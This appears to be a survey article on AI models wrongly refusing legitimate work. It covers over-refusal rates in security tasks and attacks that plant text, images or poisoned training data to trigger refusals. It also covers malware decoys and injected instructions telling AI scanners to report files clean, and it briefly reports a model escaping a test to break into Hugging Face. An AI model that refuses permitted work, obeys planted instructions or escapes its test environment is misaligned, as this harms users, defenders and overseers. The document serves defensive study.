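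Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. This is an anecdote from someone whose business benefits when customers use several models, but it suggests that a wrongful block can harm the developer as well as the user.

### Refusals in security work

Security teams are especially likely to be wrongly blocked because they routinely handle the tools and traces of attacks. In *The safety penalty*, Cisco's security research group Talos argues that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage, because an analyst who is refused during a live incident has to go back to working by hand, while the attacker can choose a model with fewer restrictions. Talos recommends that security teams control their own safeguards or keep a less restricted model in reserve. It sells security services,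 so it has a commercial interest in how companies organise their defences.

Talos's main example is a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model it could run itself. This is one case, and Talos gives neither the length of the delay nor a general refusal rate.

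*Choose your fighter*, Cisco Talos' comparison of models for security work, reports how often safeguards blocked one legitimate task. Talos asked models to examine about 80,000 simulated log records and decide whether they were real or synthetic, which involved no attack on anything. In early trials with Fable, safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts, including all eight at the highest reasoning setting. Half of the 20 planned reviews never produced an answer, even with retries. Talos was using an account in Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals, which is supposed to relax the safeguards.

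The 68% rate is compatible with "fewer than 5% of sessions" because the first figure comes from a single security task and the second from all use. The Talos sample is also small, and retries of the same review aren't independent. However, the task itself doesn't explain the blocks, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had no safety refusals on it at low or medium reasoning settings and only a few at higher ones.

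A much larger study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live computers against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised all of the work, so every refusal was a wrongful block. Of the 2024 models studied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

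| Requests from defenders | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement that the work was authorised | 21.8% |
| The same tasks, reworded without that statement | 13.7% |
| System hardening (closing off weaknesses) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused requests with attack vocabulary 2.72 times as often as other requests. But the overall refusal rate is so close to the rate without such words that only about 5% of requests can have contained them. Those requests account for roughly one refusal in eight, so the listed words explain only a small part of the problem. Campbell and colleagues also trained one program to predict refusals from the listed words and statements of authorisation, and another to predict them from numerical representations of each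 prompt's meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.572 and the second 0.827. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to attacks, which a list of forbidden words would not capture.

More surprisingly, models refused more often when users said the work was authorised. Users might mention authorisation mainly when a request is sensitive, which would produce the same pattern. The rewording test partly rules this out, because removing the statement while keeping the task the same lowered the refusal rate by about eight percentage points. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. They also report a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation, but judging by the other percentages, this group contained only about ten requests.

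The study probably overstates outright refusals, because its software searched for stock phrases and counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. A vague answer may be no more useful than a refusal to a defender in the middle of an attack, but it is a different failure. The 2024 results also don't show how current models behave. Log analysis drew no refusals in the competition, but Fable failed at log review in Talos's trials.

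Talos argues that refusals help attackers, but this depends on how much better the restricted models are than freely available ones. Talos believes that freely available models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Anthropic's review of the Amazon report supports this for routine work, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration. Blocking that work slows defenders and denies attackers very little. For the hardest tasks, Anthropic maintains that the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other. If so, blocking those tasks withholds help that attackers can't get elsewhere, which may justify a higher rate of wrongful blocks.

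## Text planted to get other people's content blocked

Biologists and security analysts who used Fable 5 set off its classifiers with their own words, but a third party can also cause a refusal by planting text in material that someone else's request will include. Suppose a company's support assistant looks up pages on a public wiki before it answers. A stranger edits one of those pages, and later a customer asks an ordinary question. The assistant fetches the page and sends it to the model with the question. The classifier flags the combined text, and the customer, who never saw the page, is refused.

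Security researchers call any attack that makes a service unavailable to its users a denial of service. The familiar kind floods a server with traffic, whereas this kind relies on the classifier's false positives. Write u for what the user typed, c for everything else in the request, and c′ for the same material after the attacker has tampered with it. The attack succeeds when

f(u + c) = safe, but f(u + c′) = unsafe,

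where + means joining the texts together. The user's purpose is the same in both cases, so every success is a negative flip. Attackers rarely know exactly what the victim will type, so they want this to hold for as many different u as possible.

### Four ways in

Researchers have tested four entry points. One is the prompt template, the fixed text that an application wraps around the user's input.

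| Entry point | What the attacker has to do | Who gets refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Alter a file on the victim's computer, or persuade the victim to install a bad template | The victim, on every request that uses the template |
| Retrieved document | Add a page to a collection that the system searches | Anyone whose question brings up the page |
| Image | Post a picture that other people will reuse | Anyone who uploads the picture to a service with a vulnerable guard |
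| Fine-tuning data | Slip examples into the data that a developer trains on | Any user of the resulting model, or only those whose requests contain a chosen phrase or topic |

These routes demand very different levels of access, so a high success rate for one doesn't make it a bigger threat than another. Someone who can rewrite files on your computer could just break the program. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, reply that a planted string is stealthier than shutting the program down, and that people often download templates from strangers anyway. That is reasonable, but the template route is still fairly demanding compared with editing a public page, which requires no break-in.

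### Short strings in a prompt template

Zhang and his co-authors ran the main early experiments on this kind of attack. They tested three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, the small chatbot Vicuna, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The harmless requests included everyday questions, programming tasks, maths problems and reading comprehension. The success rate was the share of these requests that the safeguard blocked once the attacker's string was in place.

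An attacker with a copy of Llama Guard 3's weights could get 97.4% of requests blocked by inserting a string of ordinary English words, about 30 characters long on average. When the researchers also banned a list of toxic words from the strings, the average length grew to about 49 characters and the strings still blocked 97.6% of requests, so a simple blocklist of alarming words would not have stopped the attack. The strings worked less well at a random position in the request than at the end, and long requests were harder to block than short ones.

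Newer versions of the guard did worse. Averaged over the study's seven settings, the attack's success rate was about 76% against the first Llama Guard and 93% against the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers had paid little attention to deliberately caused false positives. These results fit the earlier finding that lists of harm-associated words can make guard models block meaningless text.

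The attack was weaker when the attacker could only send queries and see the replies. In that setting, adding strings to the end of requests got 85% of them blocked by Llama Guard 3, 53% by GPT-3.5 and under 16% by GPT-4o. Strings built for Llama Guard 3 got 66% of requests blocked by its predecessor, but only 0.7% by GPT-4o.

For the fine-tuning attack, the researchers trained OpenAI's models on examples in which the assistant refused harmless questions. Ten such examples led GPT-3.5 to refuse 57% of harmless requests. The paper's headline figure, a 78% refusal rate after 20 examples, comes from a variant in which the attacker must also be able to add an innocent-looking sentence to the victim's prompt. On GPT-4o, the same two attacks produced refusal rates of only 2.3% and 12.5%.

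Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences borrowed from work on jailbreaks. One randomly alters the text before the guard reads it, and the other adds a protective prompt optimised against attacks. The attack's success rate fell but stayed at 40% or more, and the guard performed much worse on ordinary traffic, catching under 30% of harmful requests and flagging over 10% of harmless ones. More practically, the researchers advise users who suddenly see many refusals to inspect the whole pipeline by hand. Because the string sits in a file on the user's own machine, deleting it ends the attack.

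### Newer models ignore the crude versions

Zhang and colleagues say GPT-4o's resistance comes from step-by-step reasoning. This is doubtful, since OpenAI didn't train GPT-4o to reason at length before answering. The model may just be better at telling stray text from the user's request.

Later results on retrieved documents are similar. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) introduced MutedRAG, an attack that plants an openly harmful instruction in a document so that a model reading it refuses to answer. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on nine models using a public set of search questions. The attack blocked 75% of questions on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, but under 6% on GPT-5.2. The rate for an older attack, which appends meaningless text to a document, fell from 64% to 22%.

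The problem does not seem to be going away. Li and colleagues then tried documents with neither gibberish nor instructions. Each one reads like an encyclopedia entry or a legal notice and presents the subject of a harmless question as restricted, because it is supposedly dangerous, discriminatory or legally off limits. The document acts as a topical frame, because it makes answering look irresponsible to the model without changing the question.

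The attacker in this study writes one document per question, tests it on a separate model, and adds it to the collection that the target system searches. The attacker never queries the target or sees its other documents. Li and colleagues took 200 questions from each of three public datasets. GPT-5.2 failed to answer 76% of those from Natural Questions, 69% of those from MS MARCO and 95% of those from HotpotQA. Across all nine models, the lowest failure rate on any dataset was 46%.

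Most of the attack's failures on GPT-5.2 occurred because the search didn't find the planted document. On Natural Questions, the search included the document in the five retrieved passages 82% of the time, and the model refused 76% of the time, so it refused in roughly nine of every ten cases where the document was retrieved. On MS MARCO, it refused in about 97% of such cases.

These figures come from reduced samples, because the researchers rightly excluded questions that a model couldn't answer even when there was no attack. Judging by the reported percentages, GPT-5.2's 95% is based on about 65 questions. The figures also count any reply stating that the model was unable to answer, and some of those replies may reflect conflicting sources rather than a safety refusal.

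There is some evidence that safety training is involved in many of these cases. In five open models, Li and colleagues measured how far each request moved the internal activations along a direction that separates refusals from ordinary answers. The planted documents consistently pushed the activations towards refusal. The older attacks did so on Llama 3 8B but much less on more capable models, which matches how the models behaved.

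This attack is limited because it needs a separate document for each question. The attacker has to guess what people will ask, whereas Zhang's strings work on nearly anything the victim types. Guessing isn't hard when a company's customers all ask about refunds, and generating a document takes only about nine model calls and 17,000 tokens. Shutting down a general assistant this way would be much harder.

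### Why one document works on many models

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write the documents and revise them according to how a test model responded. When the test model was Llama 3 8B, the finished documents blocked 83% of the Natural Questions set on GPT-5.2, a far stronger model from a different company. They also blocked between 58% and 85% on the other seven models, so the effect doesn't depend on GPT-5.2 reading its own writing. Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call alignment homogeneity. Developers train their models to refuse similar categories of request for similar reasons, so a text that gets a question refused by one model tends to get it refused by the others. Xue and colleagues found that refusal training attaches refusals to harmless parts of harmful requests, so if several companies train on similar harmful requests, their models could pick up similar accidental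 triggers.

To test the idea, Li and colleagues checked whether the same documents blocked the same models more often than chance would predict. They took 200 questions with usable results from all nine models and counted, for each question, the number C of models that the document blocked. If the models failed independently of one another, the variance of C would be

Var(C) = Σ pₘ(1 − pₘ),

where pₘ is the share of questions on which model m was blocked. The observed variance was 3.2 times as large.

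Suppose nine models are each blocked 65% of the time. An average document would block about six of them. If the blocks were independent, the variance would be 9 × 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 2.0, and the standard deviation would be 1.4 models. At 3.2 times that variance, the standard deviation is 2.6. Many more documents would then fall at the extremes, blocking nearly every model or almost none.

The overlap also appears between models from different developers. Li and colleagues ranked questions by how many models from other families the document had blocked, and used the ranking to predict whether it would block a given model. The predictions scored 0.80 on average, where 0.5 is chance. A program that used only the words in the question and document scored 0.47 when they tested it separately for each model and question set, so specific danger words don't seem to explain the pattern.

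This is good evidence that the models share a weakness, but weaker evidence that safety training causes it. Some documents may be convincing enough to fool many models, whatever their training. All nine models were safety-trained, so the study can't show how models without that training would respond. Comparing them with versions of the same models that had no refusal training would help settle the question.

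### Defences against planted documents

Li and colleagues tested six defences with GPT-5.2 as the target. The table shows the share of questions that still went unanswered.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Reword the user's question | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Filter retrieved passages for injected instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
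| Drop passages that don't fit the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Check each refusal a second time | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Screen new documents for plausibility | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Screen new documents with a fake-news detector | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

None of these works reliably on all three sets. The instruction filter removes little because the topical documents contain no instructions. The same kind of filter is very effective against documents that do. An older attack, which hides a command to refuse inside a safety warning, blocked 88% of HotpotQA questions on GPT-5.2, but none after the researchers screened new documents with the filter. The topical documents still blocked 76% under the same screening.

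Some figures in the table are higher with a defence than without one. Filters can remove honest passages and keep the planted one, which makes the model less likely to answer. The second check of refusals is perhaps the most disappointing result, since it seems like the obvious remedy. It fails because the checker also reads the plausible reason for refusing that the planted document supplies.

Better search didn't help much either. Several improved retrieval systems found the planted document more often than the basic one did, and with one of them the refusal rate on Natural Questions rose to 90%, the highest of the group. The attack remained largely effective even when the researchers gave the model all the documents with correct answers. Operators are probably better off controlling who can add documents than trying to recognise bad ones afterwards, although they can't do this if their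 system searches the open web.

### Pictures that look harmful to a guard

Images can also cause wrongful blocks. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* tested guard models that screen pictures together with text. The researchers slightly changed the pixels in photographs of everyday scenes so that each photograph still looked ordinary to a person, but the guard's internal representation of it resembled that of a violent or sexual image. They then paired each photograph with realistic requests that the attacker couldn't have known, such as asking to remove the background.

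The four guards wrongly flagged between 76% and 86% of these requests, compared with at most 0.4% for the original pictures. In that test, each colour value could change by up to 16 steps out of 255. Halving the limit lowered the range only to 70–81%. Some viewers might notice the changes, although the paper calls them imperceptible. Its own measure of visible difference, on which identical pictures score 0, reached 0.31 at the higher limit.

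The researchers could also choose which violation the classifier flagged. About 80% of attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision produced the chosen label, either violent crime or sex-related crime. A false label like this could do more damage than a refusal if a service counts violations against an account, because the user may then lose the account and have to appeal.

Common image processing gave only partial protection. With the smaller pixel changes, the attack's success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision was 78% without defence, 71% after JPEG compression, 67% after blurring and 61% after smoothing.

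This pixel attack requires the guard's weights, and a picture built for one guard fooled the others less than 4% of the time, probably because they process images with different encoders. A service that keeps its image guard private is therefore fairly safe from it. Planted documents transfer better, perhaps because they exploit a judgement that many models have learned to make, while the pixel attack exploits the numerical details of one network. The pixel attack also doesn't use a topical frame, because it doesn't change the subject of anything a person can see or read in the picture.

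Planted text can disrupt a guard model without causing a false positive. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes text that makes the guard generate such a long analysis that it reaches its limit before giving a verdict. In one test where several AI agents shared a system, even agents that had received no planted text completed 23% less work and waited around two minutes at a time for the overloaded guard. In the paper's experiments, a system that failed open (allowed content when the guard gave no verdict) eventually let through malicious content that the guard would normally have blocked.

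### What has happened outside the laboratory

Every success rate given so far comes from laboratory tests. The researchers used public datasets and mostly set up the systems themselves, and none planted anything in a live service. They also didn't test the models that OpenAI and Anthropic were selling in late 2026, and Li and colleagues included no Claude model. Real incidents have occurred, but the best documented one was unrelated to topic.

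Anthropic published a test string that let software developers trigger a refusal on demand. Since Claude 4, a response that the company's classifiers interrupt can end without any message, and developers need to check that their programs handle this. But the string worked for anyone who could get it into the model's input. Frichette points out in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that one planted copy could disable a service for a long time. If an application saved the conversation and resent it with each new message, every later request would also fail until someone removed the string.

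People soon used it against unwanted AI visitors. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes putting it on every page of his personal blog in response to a flood of AI-generated spam. Claude then stopped the conversation when a user asked about the blog. Whether this counts as an attack is debatable, because Aphyr was controlling access to his own writing, but the user who was refused may have had nothing to do with the spam.

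In early 2026, a Wikipedia editor used the string on Tom, an AI agent built on Claude that had been writing articles against the site's rules. According to the agent's own account, *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), someone had placed the string on its talk page, where any Wikipedia user can leave a message. Each time a scheduled job fetched the page, the session ended without an error message. The logs showed usage policy violations, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong, and finding the real cause took twelve hours. The agent's operator fixed the problem by clearing the saved context and having the software replace the string before the model could read it.

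Accounts differ on whether the string worked. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* also reports that it silenced the agent, while Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* calls the attempt a failure. The agent's account is the most detailed, and the dead sessions it describes would be hard to explain if the string had done nothing.

Anthropic had disabled the behaviour by May 2026, according to Frichette. Software can search for a fixed string and delete it, but a topical cue can take many forms, so neither the developer nor the operator has one thing to remove. The episode still shows that strangers will plant text to stop a model, that AI agents will fetch it unprompted, and that a refusal can look like an ordinary software fault.

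A case that came to light in October 2026 does seem to involve topic. *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026) examines programs that websites use to recognise visitors by small differences in how their browsers draw graphics. Among the examples collected from 10,000 sites, one contained functions and messages about making biological weapons, which have no use in recognising a browser. The likeliest explanation is that someone wanted AI models to refuse to analyse the code, which would slow down anyone trying to work out what it does. That motive is an inference, and there is no measured success rate. Some malware authors use the same trick against AI scanners.

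An attacker may use a refusal to achieve another goal. The security researcher Olejnik notes that a reserved string in a document could end an automated review before its checks have run. The company that submitted the document might prefer that outcome.

### Filters as a means of censorship

Before anyone planted text for chatbots, people used automated moderation against speech they disliked. In 2021, police officers in California played pop songs while people filmed them. Social networks automatically compare uploads with a database of copyrighted recordings and can mute or remove a video that matches. One of the officers, a sheriff's deputy in Alameda County, said on camera that the video could not go on YouTube, but it was posted there anyway.

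Another method is false reporting, in which people use a group of accounts to repeatedly report someone for offences they haven't committed, hoping the volume of complaints will get that person removed from the platform. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had taken down a network in Vietnam that used false reports against activists and other critics of the government.

Neither method uses a topical cue. The music works because the system matches recordings, so it would work equally well with a video of a birthday party. False reports work because the system responds to complaints, whatever the post is about. These cases show that people have a motive to set off filters against others and will act on it, but not that surrounding text can make a classifier suppress a post.

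Someone could publish pages that make a politician's record or a company's accident look legally off limits, so that AI assistants decline to discuss it. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this could work for predictable questions if an assistant retrieved the pages. The censor would have an advantage over someone who spreads false answers, because a refusal contains no claim to check. But on the open web, the planted pages would compete with many others in the search results, and an assistant that refused to discuss a famous accident would attract attention.

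Someone with access to a model's training can censor more thoroughly. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that adds examples to safety training data so that the model refuses questions on harmless topics the attacker chooses and answers others normally. The attack is therefore harder to notice than the fine-tuning attack on GPT-3.5, which produced refusals on every kind of task. An evaluator who measured refusals only on a general set of harmless questions could miss it.

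The paper also examines a system that uses a language model to summarise job applications before selecting candidates. Poisoning the model against one category of applicant led the system to reject CVs in that category. The rejected applicants never talk to the model or see its refusal, so they would only learn that they hadn't got the job.

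## Decoy text that makes AI malware scanners refuse

Malware authors plant text in their own files to make an AI scanner refuse, because a refusal may help a file get past the scanner. Someone who plants similar text to make a support assistant refuse its customers usually wants the refusal for its own sake.

### From a refusal to a missed detection

Code can contain comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program. A malware author can therefore put a paragraph about nuclear weapons in a comment without changing how the malware works. But a scanner that sends the whole file to a language model sends the comment too.

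The model's task is only to describe what the program does. But if the comment looks like a request for help with a weapon, the model may refuse to continue, leaving the scanner without a verdict on the code. This refusal is a wrongful block, because the request was legitimate and analyzing the file wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

The damage depends on how the scanner handles a missing verdict. Suppose it raises an alarm only when the AI model's reply contains the word "malicious". A refusal may well not contain that word, and then the malware gets through as if it were clean. Such a scanner fails open, even if its designers never thought about refusals. A scanner that fails closed would hold the file until something else had checked it.

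Let r be the probability that the decoy makes the model refuse, m the probability that the model misses the malware when it does give a verdict, and o the share of refused files that the scanner lets through. Then the malware's chance of passing is

P(pass) = r · o + (1 − r) · m.

Suppose the model normally misses 5% of malware and the decoy makes it refuse 40% of the time. If the scanner fails open (o = 1), the decoy raises the malware's chance of passing from 5% to 43%. If the scanner fails closed (o = 0) and the later check catches all the malware it receives, the decoy lowers the chance to 3%, because some files that the model would have missed go to the later check instead.

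Many scanners also run checks that don't involve a language model. If these independently catch 90% of malware, the chance of getting through falls from 43% to 4.3% with the decoy and from 5% to 0.5% without it. The decoy still makes the malware almost nine times as likely to get through, although the scanner will usually catch it. Assuming independence probably overstates the protection, since heavily disguised code can defeat several checks at once. All these numbers are invented, and the documented cases provide little evidence about the real values of r and o.

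### Hades

In early June 2026, the security company Socket found a wave of malware on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install packages. SC Media reports that Socket announced 37 malicious files across 19 packages on a Sunday and 23 more the next day. The malware was a variant known as Hades. Some files were infected versions of real packages that biologists use, while others had names very similar to those of popular packages. The malware searched developers' machines for passwords, cloud credentials and access tokens for publishing software. The attackers could use a stolen token to infect more packages.

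Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a large comment at the top of the JavaScript file that did the stealing. The comment combined fake system instructions with text on forbidden topics, which SC Media identifies as biological and nuclear weapons. The scrambled malware came after the comment.

Placing the comment first also helps the attacker because some scanners send the model only the beginning of a long file, which may contain little except the decoy. Socket says the model in a weak system could then refuse, confuse the comment with its real instructions, or reach a verdict before reading any of the malware.

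The attackers probably wanted their apparent jailbreak to fail. The fake instructions in the comment told the model that its safety rules no longer applied, but the attackers had no use for a weapon design. As Tom's Hardware's *Hades malware campaign now tricks AI bots by injecting text* explains, they could benefit if the model's safeguards worked and stopped the scan early.

Socket's report names no security product that missed Hades because of the comment. The only account of a named model failing is second-hand. *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026), a summary of the Tom's Hardware article by the news agency Report, says that Anthropic's Claude halted its analysis when the researchers tested it. Even if that is accurate, a model's refusal does not show that a scanner passed the file.

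Socket's own AI scanner described one of the Hades packages as malicious, but that package didn't include the JavaScript file with the decoy. It contained only a loader, a small program that searches the computer for that file and runs it. The detection therefore isn't evidence that the scanner can withstand the decoy.

Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that the attackers published six of the wave's infected packages in under a minute and that the company quarantined all six within half an hour. The attackers had uploaded them with a JavaScript tool instead of the usual Python ones. Endor Labs considered this an immediate red flag, and a comment inside the file can't hide it.

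### GuardBreaker

A Russia-aligned hacking group used a simpler decoy against a target in Ukraine. The group put a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon in a script written in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. The security company ESET found the script and named the technique GuardBreaker. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), the script's real purpose was to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that delivers more malware.

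Security researchers track the group as UAC-0099. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, which covered ESET's first announcement at the end of August, reports that the group typically targets transport and energy organisations. UAC-0099 breaks into networks and has passed promising targets to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. Hackers with serious aims were therefore using the decoy within about three months of the Hades reports, although there is no evidence that UAC-0099 copied the idea from Hades.

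The group already took precautions against human analysts. In other recent attacks, its malware checked whether the computer was running common analysis tools. ESET reads the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 now expects its targets to use AI in their defences too. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the comment works. Adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the group had little reason to test it first.

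ESET does not name any scanner that failed. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) reports that no model or security product had been publicly identified as bypassed by the technique. The attack on the Ukrainian target is real, but there is no public evidence that the comment contributed to it.

### The fingerprinting script

The browser-recognition script that veritas examined in October 2026 gives better evidence that decoys can stop a current model. veritas asked OpenAI's Astra to untangle the script and explained that its function names, some of which referred to poisons and lethal doses, were deliberately misleading. Astra refused, citing safety risks around biological research, and refused again with a setting called Daybreak Blue. GLM-5.3 did the analysis when given the same request.

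The script contained other decoys besides the function names. A long string of characters that are invisible on screen contained fake system instructions asking for help with cyberattacks, tax evasion, biological weapons and illegal drugs. The string also mentioned the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and another part of the script mentioned Taiwanese independence. Chinese companies have to censor both subjects, so veritas thinks the author wanted to stop Chinese models as well. The political references did not stop GLM-5.3, which is a Chinese model.

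Another part of the script runs only outside a browser, and only on computers with a particular setting. It opens files that often hold passwords, tries to download a program, and gathers information about the machine. veritas describes this code as seemingly malicious. Some of it could be bait too, because the code that opens the files discards what it reads, and the download address works only inside a local network. If so, the script's author may have wanted an AI system to mistake the script for malware, or to waste effort on code that would never run on a visitor's computer.

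Some of the commands in that part write more decoy text, including passages about self-harm, into new files. An AI agent that ran the script in a test environment and then read those files would encounter decoys again. The author seems to have planned for both models that read a program's code and models that observe it running.

This is the only one of the three cases with a first-hand account of a named model refusing. The refusal was a wrongful block, but it didn't become a wrongful pass because a person reading the replies noticed it and tried another model. An unattended scanner that failed open would have had nobody to do this. The result comes from one script and a few attempts, so it doesn't provide a refusal rate for Astra or any other model.

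### Text that tells the model to report a clean file

Some planted text is meant to produce a false verdict instead of a refusal. ESET cites another security company, StepSecurity, which found a prompt in the same broad campaign as Hades with instructions for any model reading the file to disregard the malicious code and report the package as clean. This is ordinary prompt injection, which doesn't need a forbidden topic and works only if the model follows the instructions.

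A third technique relies on length. ESET describes a JavaScript package whose main file repeated a short, flattering phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the attacker apparently hoped the repetition would leave no room for the malware.

These techniques affect scanners differently:

| Planted text | Likely result if it works | Scanner that fails open | Scanner that fails closed |
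|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden topic | The model refuses | Passes the file | Holds the file |
| Instruction to report the file as clean | The model gives a false "clean" verdict | Passes the file | Passes the file |
| Very long filler | The model gives no verdict, or judges only the filler | Passes the file | Holds the file if there is no verdict |

A false "clean" verdict is harder for the scanner to detect than a missing verdict caused by a refusal, because it looks like any other verdict. Failing closed, which blocks files that have no verdict, therefore solves only part of the problem.

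An attacker can also combine weapons text with an instruction to return a false verdict, but the two may interfere with each other. If the weapons text makes the model refuse, the model won't give the false verdict. A scanner that fails closed would then block the file, even though the instruction alone might have worked.

### How often planted text works

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples that contained language meant to influence automated analysis. Cisco Talos collected the samples between January 2025 and July 2026 from four malware families, FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. In Talos's tests, the most effective techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

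The earliest of the four, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI systems, describes the script as harmless code that only does simple arithmetic. The file contains no such arithmetic. This is an attempt to get the script wrongly judged harmless, since nothing in the comment would make a model refuse on safety grounds.

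Over the 15 months after someone first uploaded FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different actors. None of these scripts was a variant of FRUITSHELL. The actors had just copied the comment. This shows that the technique spreads easily, but not that it works, because people also copy tricks that don't work, especially when copying takes no effort.

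In *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter about the same research, Cadieux (2026) reports that the techniques range from simple comments to "template spraying", which targets specific language models. They appear in both crude and sophisticated malware. MANTLEMAZE also exploits flawed drivers, the low-level programs that control hardware, to switch off security software. A scanner that detected only the planted text would have found a warning sign but told the defender little about what the malware could do.

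Cadieux gives 35% as the rate for the techniques in general. Fetterman, more precisely, gives it as the rate for the best ones, so the typical technique presumably did worse. The figure also shouldn't be used to estimate how often Hades or GuardBreaker succeeds, because neither is among the four families and an outcome in the attacker's favour isn't necessarily a refusal.

Analysing each file several times may not solve the problem. If one model's verdicts on the same file varied at random and the attack worked 35% of the time, it would succeed in all three of three independent runs in only about 4% of cases. But the same overall figure could also arise if a technique almost always worked on some models and almost never on others. Repeating the analysis with a vulnerable model would then achieve very little, and the defender would need a different model.

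The study also doesn't measure how common planted text is. Talos searches for such malware, so its 84 samples aren't a random selection. They are also very few compared with the number of files VirusTotal receives each day, though Talos has surely missed some. For now, the technique seems easy to use and moderately effective at best, and is probably still rare.

### Why the text can give the malware away

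Malware authors normally hide their code by scrambling or encrypting it, but a language model has to be able to read a decoy. Fetterman concludes that decoy text must always be plaintext and that defenders can therefore always detect it.

Detection takes slightly more work with the fingerprinting script, because a person who opens the file can't see the invisible characters and a search for suspicious English words would miss them. But the function names were visible, and software can search for the invisible characters themselves, since long runs of them are unusual in a program.

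Choosing what to search for is harder. Cadieux advises security teams to treat commands addressed to analysis systems as suspicious. This should catch the comment in FRUITSHELL and the fake instructions in Hades, since legitimate programs rarely need instructions about what an AI analyst should conclude. It might miss GuardBreaker's comment, which reads like an ordinary user's request, and it would miss the function names in the fingerprinting script, which aren't commands.

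A broader rule that flags every file mentioning weapons or poisons would catch all three decoys, but it would also flag biosecurity software and the collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test guard models. The scanner would then treat topic as a sign of harm, just as the refusing model does.

Socket says the comment in Hades is not "a magical bypass against static detection", meaning checks that examine a file without running it. These checks have no safety policy that a paragraph about nuclear weapons could trigger, and neither do behavioural checks, which run the program and watch for suspicious actions such as collecting passwords. Some static checks compare the file with patterns from known malware, which extra text doesn't remove. Others measure how random the data looks, because scrambled code tends to look more random than ordinary code. Others work out the program's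 structure and can discard comments in the process.

This is reassuring for scanners that use a language model as one check among several, but less so for new malware that matches no known pattern, where the model's analysis would be most useful. If the other checks find nothing and the model refuses, the scanner has no evidence either way, and a system that fails open lets the file through.

### Strict models or careless scanners

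People in the security industry disagree about what these cases reveal. Some see them as a downside of strict refusals. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that defenders have a natural advantage because they need to notice an attacker only once. Refusals weaken this advantage by slowing or stopping an investigation. Even if the system sends the refused work to a person, the attacker gains time. The newsletter recommends letting security teams temporarily lift specific safeguards.

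The fingerprinting script supports this view, because veritas told Astra about the trick in advance and still got a refusal. Many defenders get such refusals in ordinary security work. But developers can't simply have a model ignore forbidden topics during code analysis, because people with harmful aims could then hide their requests in a program and ask the model to explain it. Some strictness is defensible until models can reliably distinguish between describing a suspicious comment and fulfilling the request inside it.

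Others blame the design of the scanner. Fetterman, who also works at Talos, wants developers to build analysis systems that always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. Socket likewise describes the decoy as a trick against "naive" systems that rely on a language model for the first decision. BugsToday adds that a refusal should prompt further investigation, never approval.

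ESET points out that today's language models have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. A scanner can mark a file's contents as untrusted, but it can't guarantee that the model will treat them that way. But the scanner can control what happens after a refusal, because ordinary software handles that step.

The scanner's design therefore seems to be a more important cause of missed detections than the model's refusals. In the earlier formula, the term r · o is zero when o = 0, however often the model refuses. A scanner that fails open can also miss malware because of crashes, timeouts and overlong files, so a more permissive model would fix only one of its problems.

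The strictness of the model matters more for delays. A service that receives two million files a day, as VirusTotal does, would have to recheck about 2,000 of them daily if it held one in every thousand because of refusals. Attackers could increase that number by putting decoys in harmless files. ESET also warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that need human review, which would slow defenders down even if no malware got through.

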